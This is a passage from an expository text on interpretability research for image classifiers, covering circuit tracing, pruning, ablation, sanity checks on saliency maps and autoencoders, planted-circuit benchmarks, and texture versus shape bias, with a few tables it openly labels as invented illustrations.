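The car and dog-head circuits in InceptionV1 come closer to the cat example because they include the connections between parts. Olah and colleagues found them by reading the weights between units they had already named. The car unit has strong positive weights from a car-window detector at the top of its sliding window and a wheel detector at the bottom, and a strong connection from a car-body detector.

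In the more elaborate dog-head circuit, one pathway detects heads facing left and another detects heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and later units respond to both. Units for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side of the neck. If this account is right, the network's response depends on how the eyes, snout and fur are arranged, not just on whether they are present.

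The weights are facts about the network, but much of the rest is interpretation. The units are named mainly after the photographs and synthetic images that activate them most strongly, and these can mislead. Olah and colleagues ran a stronger test on the simpler curve detectors. They set the weights of a new detector by hand, following their account of how the circuit works, and it behaved much like the original. They argue that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change, but they left this test of the dog-head circuit for later and describe no such test for the car circuit. One could test the car circuit by moving the wheel weights to the top and the window weights to the bottom, which should make the unit respond to upside-down cars.

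Reading weights also ignores how active the earlier units are. A weight of 0.9 from a unit with activation 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.3 from a unit with activation 5 contributes 1.5. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) raise a related objection to the car circuit, whose diagram leaves out all the other connections into the car unit. They ask what justifies keeping only the connections shown, and how much of the unit's behaviour would survive without the others.

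### Thirteen connections out of 12,864

They answer this question for any chosen unit with their own method, which prunes kernels, the small grids of weights that each connect one channel to a channel in the next layer. They score each kernel much as Andrade and Konkle later scored weights, but by its effect on the chosen unit instead of on a category's output. They add up these scores over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, keep the highest-scoring kernels and set the rest to zero, without changing the remaining weights. They then calculate the correlation between the unit's activations before and after pruning.

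One filter in AlexNet's third convolutional layer depended on 12,864 kernels. When all but 13 were removed, its activations still correlated highly with the originals, and the whole circuit from pixels to filter fit in one diagram. The strongest path in the diagram seems to detect a magenta dot to the right of centre, although the filter's synthetic image had suggested something more complicated.

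Some filters kept a high correlation with only 0.1% of their kernels, while others deteriorated quickly. Choosing kernels by this score worked better than keeping the largest weights or a random selection. Correlation ignores scale, so a pruned filter with activations half as strong would still score 1, even though the next layer might respond quite differently to it. The example also comes from the third of five convolutional layers, where one would expect to find colours and simple shapes. A filter that detects something more complex, such as a tail, might need far more than 13 kernels.

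### Does a unit for cats and cars detect one thing or two?

Hamblin and colleagues also use pruning to study polysemantic units. They consider a unit that responds to both cats and cars, as one in InceptionV1 does. The unit might detect a feature that cats and cars share but people overlook, or two separate computations might happen to end at the same unit. If it detects a shared feature, keeping only the kernels needed for its response to cats should also preserve its response to cars.

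Researchers trained an AlexNet with an extra penalty to make its connections sparser. One of its units responds to both terrier faces and metal cylinders with horizontal lines. The researchers pruned the network once to preserve the unit's response to terriers and once to preserve its response to cylinders, producing two subcircuits. As they removed more kernels, each subcircuit lost the response it was not meant to preserve well before it lost the other. The two subcircuits used much the same kernels in the first layer but differed more in later layers.

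As a control, Hamblin and colleagues mixed the terrier and cylinder images, split them randomly into halves, and pruned one subcircuit for each half. This time the subcircuits overlapped heavily, and each preserved the response to both halves. The original subcircuits therefore separated because terriers differ from cylinders, not merely because they were pruned on different images.

Separate computations don't always mean separate concepts. Hamblin and colleagues ran a similar test on a filter that detects circles. Subcircuits for arcs at different angles shared less than a tenth of their kernels, although a person would call both arcs parts of a circle. The dog-head circuit also has separate pathways for heads facing left and right. A unit that detects only tails might likewise have one subcircuit for raised tails and another for curled ones. Pruning can show that a unit's response has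 two sources, but a person still has to decide whether they belong to one concept.

### Tracing circuits automatically

Tracing circuits by hand is too slow for large networks, so several groups have automated it. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) scores each pair of units in neighbouring layers by multiplying the earlier unit's activation by its influence on the later one. The algorithm picks a fixed number of units per layer and revises the choice until it stops changing. Given 100 photographs of cars, it recovered all four units of the hand-traced car circuit in InceptionV1, plus other units that respond to cars.

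To test whether the network uses this circuit, they then replaced the activations along its paths with those from a photograph of bananas. This changed the output for sports cars more than doing the same to circuits chosen by weight size, by another attribution method or at random, which is causal evidence for the car circuit. But a banana photograph lacks the road as well as the car, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

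A second experiment ties the effect more closely to a concept. Rajaram and colleagues retrained InceptionV1 on images that each contain two small photographs, such as a tabby cat and a pair of pyjamas, on a plain background. Each label names both concepts in the image. They used images of two tabbies to find a "tabby" circuit, blocked it, and did the same for the other concepts. Accuracy fell on labels that included the blocked concept and rose slightly on the rest. Removing random units, or those with the largest weights, had a negligible effect, which is another reason not to trace circuits by weight size alone.

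When Rajaram and colleagues blocked the "sports car" circuit and showed the network a sports car beside a loafer, it gave roughly equal probabilities to all the labels that included a loafer. The network had lost information about the car but kept information about the shoe. However, each small photograph has its own background, so the "tabby" circuit might partly detect background objects such as sofas.

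In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) trace concept directions instead of units. They group similar image segments in each layer, then use a version of TCAV to measure whether a small step toward an earlier concept brings the activations closer to a later one. To check the concepts, they weakened a randomly chosen concept in each of four layers. Accuracy fell faster than when they weakened random directions.

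Subtracting a random direction is probably too weak a control. Each concept is an average of real activations, so subtracting it may remove signal that many photographs share, while a random direction is likely to contain little signal. Averages of segments from unrelated photographs would be a fairer comparison. Kowal and colleagues report only a correlation for the connections. Concepts with strong paths to a label tended to produce a high output for that label when the network received only their segments.

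Their maps do suggest where to look for parts such as tails and paws. By the last layer before the output, the networks had about two concepts per class, typically one for the object and one for its background. If "cat" follows this pattern, the last step combines something like "cat" with something like "living room", and any separate concepts for these parts are in earlier layers.

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, use a single photograph to look for several circuits in a network. They start from units that are unusually active on the photograph. They connect a unit to one in the next layer if zeroing the first sharply lowers the second's activity and the two share enough of the photographs that activate them most. For a picture of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits, including ones for sky, flags and a clock. They tested the circuits on 100 images by zeroing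 the units inside them, the same number outside them, or the same number chosen at random.

| Network | Average output, intact | Circuit units removed | Random units removed | Outside units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

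The circuits clearly matter more than random units, especially in the two ResNets. But a lower output doesn't show that the circuit named "flags" contributes by detecting flags. The requirement for shared photographs also favours chains of units that all respond to the same thing. One published circuit, for example, goes from general blue tones to blue scales and then to blue decorations. A circuit that builds a cat from a tail and paws might fail this requirement, because the photographs that most activate a tail unit may not be among those that most activate a cat unit. The requirement also makes the circuits look coherent, which may help explain why over 90% of the 33 people in a user study found the connections appropriate.

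In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) work backward from a label. For each unit, they look for up to 16 units in the previous layer whose removal would most change which image patches activate it. They then group units that respond to similar patches. They tested whether the selected units were necessary and sufficient on 50 classes, with random units as a control. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, removing the selected units reduced accuracy almost to zero, while removing random ones had little effect. Keeping only the selected units preserved accuracy much better than keeping only random ones.

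For the label "bee", Cao and colleagues found groups of units for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Switching off these groups changed the label on photographs that ResNet-50 had wrongly labelled "bee", whereas switching off random units made almost no difference. The photographs whose "bee" output fell most when they removed each group also showed the matching feature. Such evidence could help distinguish a concept from something that looks similar, because the damage is greatest where the concept is present. However, they looked only at the most affected photographs. Comparing the average fall on all photographs with and without petals would show whether the pattern holds beyond a few striking examples.

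Chen, Li and Peng extend this work to vision transformers. They train a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to a sparse autoencoder but learns to imitate a network's computations instead of reconstructing its activations. They use its weights to map which features influence which, treating a connection as stronger if the two features are often active together. For each of 50 classes, they replace the ten most important features with their means.

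| Model | Intact accuracy | Top ten removed | Random features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 22% | 66% |
| Supervised transformer | 70% | 44% | 66% |
| DINO | 76% | 62% | 73% |

Removing random features improved CLIP's accuracy by six points, so small differences in this experiment probably mean little. The fall to 22% is much too large to dismiss. When Chen and colleagues chose CLIP's features by weight alone, accuracy fell only to 48%.

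### Could one remove the paw from "cat"?

None of these experiments removes a subnetwork for one part and checks that the other parts remain intact. The closest model for such a test is Lepori and colleagues' search for separate subtasks inside trained networks.

In one vision task used by Lepori and colleagues, a network sees four images, each containing two shapes. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touching it. The network has to find the fourth. After training the network, the researchers learned a mask for "inside" alone. They tested the resulting subnetwork on puzzles where the odd image broke only the "inside" rule and on puzzles where it broke only the "touching" rule. Then they deleted the subnetwork from the full network and ran both tests again. If separate parts of the network handle the two rules, the subnetwork should do better on the "inside" puzzles, and the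 network without it should do better on the "touching" puzzles.

The results mostly followed this pattern, but not equally for every subtask. In a ResNet-50 trained on touching shapes and the number of shapes, "touching" had a small, separable subnetwork, while "number" seemed more spread out. Lepori and colleagues also repeated the search on networks with random weights. Three sets of results, including the one for "number", did not differ significantly from this control. The other results did, so the separation they showed must depend on something the networks had learned.

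To adapt this to cats, one could use photographs in which either the paws or the head is hidden. Invented results might look like this:

| Condition | "Cat" accuracy, only paws visible | "Cat" accuracy, only head visible |
|---|---|---|
| Intact classifier | 70% | 90% |
| "Paw" subnetwork removed | 35% | 87% |
| Random subnetwork of equal size removed | 67% | 86% |

Here, removing the subnetwork lowers performance by 35 points when the network has to rely on paws and by 3 points when it can use the head. If both columns fell by 35 points, the subnetwork would be useful for recognising cats in general and the name "paw" would be unjustified. The photographs in both columns would also need the same backgrounds, since a sofa that appeared only with paws could produce the same result.

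The cat test is harder in one way, because a classifier can recognise most cats from their heads, whereas Lepori's networks had to use both rules to solve the task. A mask search might still construct a paw detector from weights that the network never uses to detect paws when it classifies cats. Removing that detector should not reduce accuracy on photographs that show only paws any more than on other photographs, so the deletion is as important as the search. The experimenter also has to choose the subtasks in advance, so the method can't discover that the network uses a part nobody thought of.

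### Abnormal activations and backup units

Ablation can make a part look important when it isn't. In the first example of this section, zeroing the tail unit made the network miss a cat whose tail was hidden. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes the same problem in transformers. Their components all read from and write to a common stream of activations, so zeroing an irrelevant component can disturb relevant ones in later layers. In the paper's experiments, zero ablation required a larger circuit than mean ablation to maintain performance, so the size of a circuit depends partly on how the experimenter ablates the rest of the network.

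*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a component's output with the constant that harms performance least. If performance still drops a lot, the network must depend on information in that output that varies from one input to the next, since no other constant would have done better.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, keep the activations realistic by editing the photograph. They cut out the object, fill the gap with plausible background, and run the edited image through a vision transformer. They then remove connections one at a time by replacing the value each carries with its value from the edited image. They leave out the connections whose removal makes little difference to the label.

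Replacing the cat in an image is a good way to find what the network does with the cat, but it can hide the network's use of a sofa. The sofa is in both images, so a connection that carries only information about the sofa has the same value before and after the replacement. The search can drop that connection even if the label depends on it. One could test for paws by editing out only the paws, and Żukowska and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to individual concepts in this way.

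Ablation can also make a part look unimportant when it has a role. Suppose a network has two tail units with activations a and b, and the "cat" output depends on the larger of them, max(a, b). If both equal 5 when a tail is visible, removing either one doesn't change the output, because the other is enough to keep the maximum at 5. Removing both would reveal that the network uses tails.

Methods that remove one unit at a time can miss such backups. These include the rankings by Bau and colleagues and the connection scores by Kwon and colleagues, who note that testing every combination is infeasible. A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and far more sets of three or more. The training method can make the problem worse. Lepori and colleagues avoided dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, because it makes networks more robust to the removal of subnetworks.

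One remedy is to select units by what they respond to instead of by their individual effects. An experimenter could remove all the units that respond to tails together and compare the damage with that from removing an equally large random set. If the network still recognises the cats it seemed to recognise by their tails, either it has another representation of tails that the selection missed or it was recognising those cats by something else.

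## Tests on networks and images where the right answer is known

Training an ordinary classifier adjusts millions of weights and leaves no record of what any of them detect. When a method reports that a unit detects tails, nobody can look up whether that is right. Agreement between methods is only weak evidence, because two methods can make the same mistake.

Researchers create tests where they know the right answer. Some apply a method to a network with random weights, which cannot contain learned concepts. Others build images from separate parts and measure how each part affects the network's output. A third group plants a mechanism in a network and checks which methods find it.

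### Networks that have learned nothing

Saliency maps, which Wang and colleagues used to check their class subnetworks, often look convincing because they trace the outline of the object. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out that an edge detector also does this, without using a classifier. They proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, though its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. If a map reflects what a network has learned about the objects in the images, it should change a lot in both tests.

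When every weight in the network was randomized, maps made from plain gradients changed, and so did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, still gave almost the same map. Someone who used it to check that a subnetwork attends to paws would therefore get much the same picture from an untrained network.

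The results for some methods depended on how the researchers compared the maps. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The bird was still visible in its map after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the signs of the values, which show whether each pixel raises or lowers the output, no longer matched those in the original map.

The randomisation test is easy to pass. Even a method that drew random dots would pass, because the dots would differ each time. Whether a method fails can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks in which each image contains two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one determines the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks. In a photograph with one prominent object, a method may outline that object whether or not the network has been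 trained, so a picture containing both a cat and a sofa would make a better test. Researchers still use the original version, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Sparse autoencoders face a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of each model with random weights. As a control that should fail, they gave the trained model a fresh random vector each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation.

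The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature and used the description to judge which marked words had actually activated it. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models, where the random networks did worse.

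A random network can have features that are easy to describe because its input already has structure. Suppose a word's vector is x = Dz, where z is a list of properties, most of them zero, and D turns the list into a vector. A random layer that multiplies x by W produces

Wx = (WD)z

The list z is unchanged, so an autoencoder may recover it even though W is untrained. Real layers are more complicated, but small simulations by Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks can preserve or even strengthen this kind of structure.

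Features in the random networks tended to fire on a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers". Those in the later layers of the trained network covered a wider range of words, and some of these broader features still had accurate descriptions. The average score did not reflect this difference because single-word features are easy to describe accurately. Colour may make image features similarly easy to describe, as it seemed to in the random ResNet-50 that Zimmermann and colleagues scored.

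A random network can score high without any learning, so only the difference between its score and the trained network's is evidence of learning. A high random score doesn't mean that the trained network's features are meaningless. For cats, it would be better to compare the two networks concept by concept, because an untrained network might well yield a feature for "orange", but a feature for "tail" that works across breeds and poses would be more surprising.

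Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has input weights, which determine when each feature fires, and output directions, which rebuild the activations. They fixed one or the other at random values, or let the output directions move only slightly from a random start. These are results for one type of autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma-2 2B, a language model:

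| Autoencoder | Variation explained | Predicting a concept from one feature (chance is 0.50) | Changing one fact and sparing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Output directions near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Output directions random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Input weights random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Machine-written descriptions scored 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the version that stayed near its random start. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders, which is a little too strong. The trained version explained significantly more variation in all 30 of their comparisons, and it was significantly better at predicting concepts in 21 and at changing facts in 20.

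The version that stayed near its random start could also change more than its name suggests. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the directions could still learn a lot within this limit.

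The more worrying result is in the last row of the table, where the autoencoder had random input weights and so could not learn which patterns its features respond to. Its best single feature still predicted concepts with an accuracy of 0.64, about three fifths as far above chance as the trained version. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck, just as some units in a large layer will match "tail".

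The evidence for vision is much more limited. Korznikov and colleagues looked at images that activated features of trained and random autoencoders on CLIP. Some trained features in two of the four layers were clearer, but many in the other two were ambiguous, and the difference from random features was not always obvious.

### Birds built from parts

Random networks show what a method should not find, but not whether it gives the right answer when there is something to find. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created images of birds to test the latter. They modelled 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which give 2,592 combinations, and chose 50 of these as species. A program renders each bird with varying angles, lighting and random background objects, and can render exactly the same scene again without the tail.

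Removing a part from a photograph usually creates an unnatural image, and the network may react to the damage instead of the missing part. To avoid this, Hesse and colleagues included birds with missing parts in the training images. If several species fitted the remaining parts, all of them counted as correct.

They then removed one part at a time and recorded how far the output for the correct species fell. An explanation should rank the parts in the same order as these falls. If ρ is the rank correlation between the two orders, the score is

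(1 + ρ) / 2

A score of 1 means the same order, 0.5 means no correlation and 0 means the reverse order. If an explanation swaps the two most important parts and gets the other three right, ρ is 0.9 and the score is 0.95. A separate completeness score measures whether the explanation picks out the parts that matter and leaves out those that don't.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of explanation method and network, including these:

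| Method | Network | Completeness | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| GradCAM | ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| RISE (hides random regions) | Vision transformer | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| BagNet (adds up scores for small patches) | BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| ProtoPNet (compares patches with stored examples) | ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

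The methods were generally better at finding the important parts than at ranking them. GradCAM passed Adebayo's randomisation tests, which check whether a map depends on what the network has learned, but its ranking on ResNet-50 was barely better than chance (ρ = 0.1). A map that passes these tests can therefore still misrepresent what the network has learned.

ProtoPNet is meant to explain a decision by showing that part of a bird looks like part of a training example. When Hesse and colleagues checked 1,000 of its matches, only 510 involved the same body part in both images. About a quarter of the patches in the test images touched no part of the bird. Without labels for the body parts, a person might have accepted many of these matches.

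The measured effects are an imperfect guide to which parts a network uses. If the 50 species are a random sample, the other four parts are still enough to identify a bird without its tail about 86% of the time. A network that uses tails may therefore lose little when one is removed, just as removing one of two units that back each other up can have no effect. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each part as if the network processed it separately, which may not be true.

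### The same design for a cat subnetwork

FunnyBirds tests explanations of a network's output, not claims about its components, but one could adapt it. An experimenter would render cats and other animals with interchangeable tails, paws and coats, train a classifier on them, and extract its supposed "tail" subnetwork. The next step would be to measure the effect of each body part twice, with the subnetwork switched on and with it switched off. These numbers are invented:

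| Change to the image | Fall in "cat" output, intact network | Fall with "tail" subnetwork off | Fall with random subnetwork off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail removed | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Paws removed | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Fur replaced with bare skin | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

With the subnetwork off, the tail loses five sixths of its effect, while the paws and fur matter almost as much as before. This subnetwork therefore affects the "cat" output mainly by processing tails. If the tail had kept its full effect, the network would be processing tails somewhere else. Rendering can also replace a cat's fur with bare skin, even though no outline can separate the fur from the cat.

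One could also plant a false cue by adding a sofa to 90% of the training images of cats, much as Goyal and colleagues did with coloured bars. In FunnyBirds the backgrounds are random, and removing a background object hardly ever lowered the output by 5% or more. FunnyBirds therefore can't test whether a method detects a network's reliance on a false cue like the sofa.

### Circuits planted in transformers

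Researchers can use rendered images to measure how much a tail matters, but not to find which weights detect it. To find those weights, they need a network whose mechanism they chose. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) presents 86 small transformers of this kind. Most start from a short program. An existing tool, Tracr, can translate such a program directly into weights, but most of those weights are zero, so the result is very unlike a trained network. Gupta and colleagues instead trained an ordinary transformer to follow the program's steps.

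Gupta and colleagues swapped one component's activation for its value on another input, as in resample ablation, made the matching swap in the program, and trained the transformer to give the same answer as the program. An earlier version of this training left components outside the circuit free to affect the output. Gupta and colleagues also required that swapping the activation of one of those components leave the answer correct. They trained their 16 main models until the models met both requirements on every validation example.

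They used these 16 models to compare ways of finding circuits. They scored each method by its AUC, here the probability that it ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it. ACDC, which tests connections one by one and drops those that make little difference, did best. It clearly beat the mask search of Cao, Sanh and Rush when the mask covered whole components (p ≈ 0.0004). A version that masked individual connections came closer to ACDC. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of a swap without performing it. The plain version did poorly, but a version that averages gradients over several steps was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. An earlier comparison on circuits that people had traced by hand had found ACDC and the mask search about equally good, so testing on known circuits revealed a difference that the earlier comparison had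 missed.

### Good behaviour from the wrong connections

In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared such methods on well-known language models and on one model with a planted circuit. For the well-known models, they measured faithfulness, the score that Chen, Li and Peng used for vision transformers, at many circuit sizes and calculated its average distance from 1. A distance of 0 means the circuits behave just like the full model at every size.

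One of their tasks is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". They tested the methods on it in GPT-2 and in the planted model:

| Method | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour (lower is better) | AUC on the planted circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, averaged over activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching, averaged over inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
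| Plain attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Actually swapping each connection | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.44 |

The first five methods are almost tied on GPT-2, but on the planted circuit they range from 0.81 to well below the random control. Averaging over inputs did best across all the tasks, but scored lower than plain attribution patching on the planted circuit. The two columns come from different networks, and Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for the slow method of swapping each connection. Random circuits scored 0.44 rather than the expected 0.5, which also suggests that small differences in the last column mean little. Even so, reproducing a model's behaviour seems to be weak evidence that a circuit contains the right connections. A "cat" subnetwork that reproduces the label perfectly could also contain the wrong ones.

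Later work has mostly improved the scores for behaviour. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight new methods that other teams entered in the benchmark. Combining several methods helped, as did discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. One entry was among the best on most tasks but did worse than plain attribution patching on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, with a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.09. The paper gives no scores for the new methods on the planted circuit.

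### Neurons against autoencoder features

The benchmark's other half is closer to the search for a tail concept. Mueller and colleagues write down a simple program with named variables that a model might be following, then look for each variable in the model's activations. For addition, one variable records whether to carry a one, which 17 + 25 requires and 30 + 47 does not. If the researchers have found the right part of the activations, copying that part from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

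They compared several ways of dividing a layer into parts. One learns new directions for each variable from examples. The others learn a mask that selects from existing parts, either the layer's plain neurons or the features of a published sparse autoencoder. For Gemma-2, the answers matched the program's after this percentage of swaps, averaged over layers:

| Variable | Learned directions | Plain neurons | Autoencoder features | Whole activation |
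|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer (science questions) | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Letter of the right answer (science questions) | 88 | 82 | 70 | 63 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Country of a city | 57 | 53 | 49 | 49 |
| Carried one in addition | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |

Learned directions did best on every variable except the carried one, partly because the method builds them specifically to pass this kind of swap. The comparison between neurons and autoencoder features is fairer because the same mask search selected both. The autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons, and usually worse. They may be easier for people to describe, as Kim and colleagues found in vision transformers, but that doesn't make them better for isolating a variable the model uses.

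In the last row, all the methods are at chance, either because they missed the carried one or because Gemma-2 doesn't add that way. Mueller and colleagues consider both possibilities. They know which variables their program uses, but that the model has them too is only a hypothesis. A failed search for a tail unit in an ordinary classifier would be just as ambiguous, but in a network built to contain one, it would count against the method.

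### Are planted mechanisms too clean?

Real mechanisms may be messier than planted ones. Each InterpBench model performs a single small task, so it has too few features to need superposition. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on these models.

They reply that the models resemble ordinary ones in important respects. In the example they show, the weights have a similar distribution to those of a normally trained transformer. When they removed the components that ACDC had rejected, the change in accuracy was closer to that in normally trained models than the change in Tracr's models was. They also argue that an easy test is still useful, because a method that can't find a circuit in a tiny model is unlikely to find one in a large model.

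The second reply is reasonable but not always right, because planting can create its own difficulties. Gupta and colleagues found that their models had very small gradients, perhaps because they had trained the models to perfect scores. This may have hurt gradient-based methods. Plain attribution patching did poorly on their models but was competitive on the larger language models in Mueller's benchmark.

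Success on a planted test may not carry over to real models either. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations by adding together about 20 of 3,200 known directions at a time, then trained four types of autoencoder on them. When all the directions were equally common, the TopK type recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none, though they still explained about 67% of the variation. When some directions were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, mostly the most common directions. On a real language model, TopK lost its advantage, and the partly random versions were again competitive with the trained one. A cat's tail is rare in most photo collections, so an autoencoder could miss a tail feature.

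A better response to the objection would be to make the planted networks messier. Gupta and colleagues suggest putting many circuits in each model and planting variables in directions instead of whole components. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which Korznikov and colleagues also used, provides artificial features that correlate with one another, as tails and fur do.

These planted circuits are all in language models or small algorithmic transformers, but the training method could also work for an image classifier. Researchers could reserve 20 channels for tails and 20 for paws, and render pairs of animals that differ in both. Copying the tail channels from animal A to animal B should change the output exactly as rendering B with A's tail would, and swapping any unreserved channel should change nothing. Spreading each concept over directions that share channels would make the test harder and probably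 more realistic. Researchers could then try mask searches, concept directions and machine-written descriptions on the same classifier and count how many of the tail and paw components each method finds.

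## When the network relies on features people would not name

Researchers deliberately gave the planted networks parts for chosen concepts, but nothing in ordinary training favours tails or paws. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that, to a classifier, a tail is no more natural than any other feature that predicts the label equally well. A network could therefore classify cats correctly using features that no list of cat parts would include.

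### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images whose shape and surface came from different things. They used style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. In their best-known example, a ResNet-50 gave a photograph of a cat a 71% probability of being a tabby. After they redrew the cat with elephant skin, the network's top answer was "Indian elephant", at 64%, and neither of its next two answers was a cat.

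The full experiment used 1,280 such images from 16 categories. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers took the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, and calculated the share that matched the shape:

| Observer | Share of shape answers |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
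| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

These shares leave out answers that matched neither, and many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

The preference for texture seems to come largely from the training photographs. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures redrawn in the style of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, its share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%. They also tested a network that could only use squares of 9 by 9 pixels, which might contain a few hairs but, in most photographs, could not contain a paw. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the right label was still among this network's top five answers 70% of the time.

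### Removing one cue at a time

A network may classify an animal by its texture when texture and shape conflict, yet still recognise the animal without its texture. Suppose a network adds up the evidence for each animal and chooses the highest total. In a normal photograph of a cat, the shape adds 3 to the total for "cat" and the fur adds 4. If elephant skin replaces the fur, the skin adds 4 to "elephant" and the shape still adds 3 to "cat", so the network chooses "elephant". But if someone blurs the original fur until it adds nothing, the network still chooses "cat", with a total of 3.

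Burgert, Stoll and colleagues raise this objection and several others in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). Style transfer put elephant skin on the background as well as on the cat, which gave the texture extra weight. It also carried over colours and fragments of shape. The icons people clicked were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They reduced texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping edges, removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale, and disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid mainly disrupts the overall shape, while a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up local shapes. They tested 20 people and 12 networks. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of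 each person's or network's accuracy on the original photographs.

| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

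Shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece intact, so a network that used only texture should have kept most of its accuracy. Instead, the basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of it. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this reliance. This gives stronger support than the elephant-skin result to the idea that networks detect cat parts, because ears and paws are local shapes. But corners and short curves are also local shapes, and people would not call them parts of a cat.

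The columns are hard to compare directly because the changes were not equally strong. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also adds straight edges that the original photographs don't have. I would not conclude from 79.5 and 27.6 that local shape matters several times as much as texture. The 2018 experiment still shows that older networks often classify images by surface texture when it contradicts the shape, though they may also be able to use shape.

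### What "fur" could be

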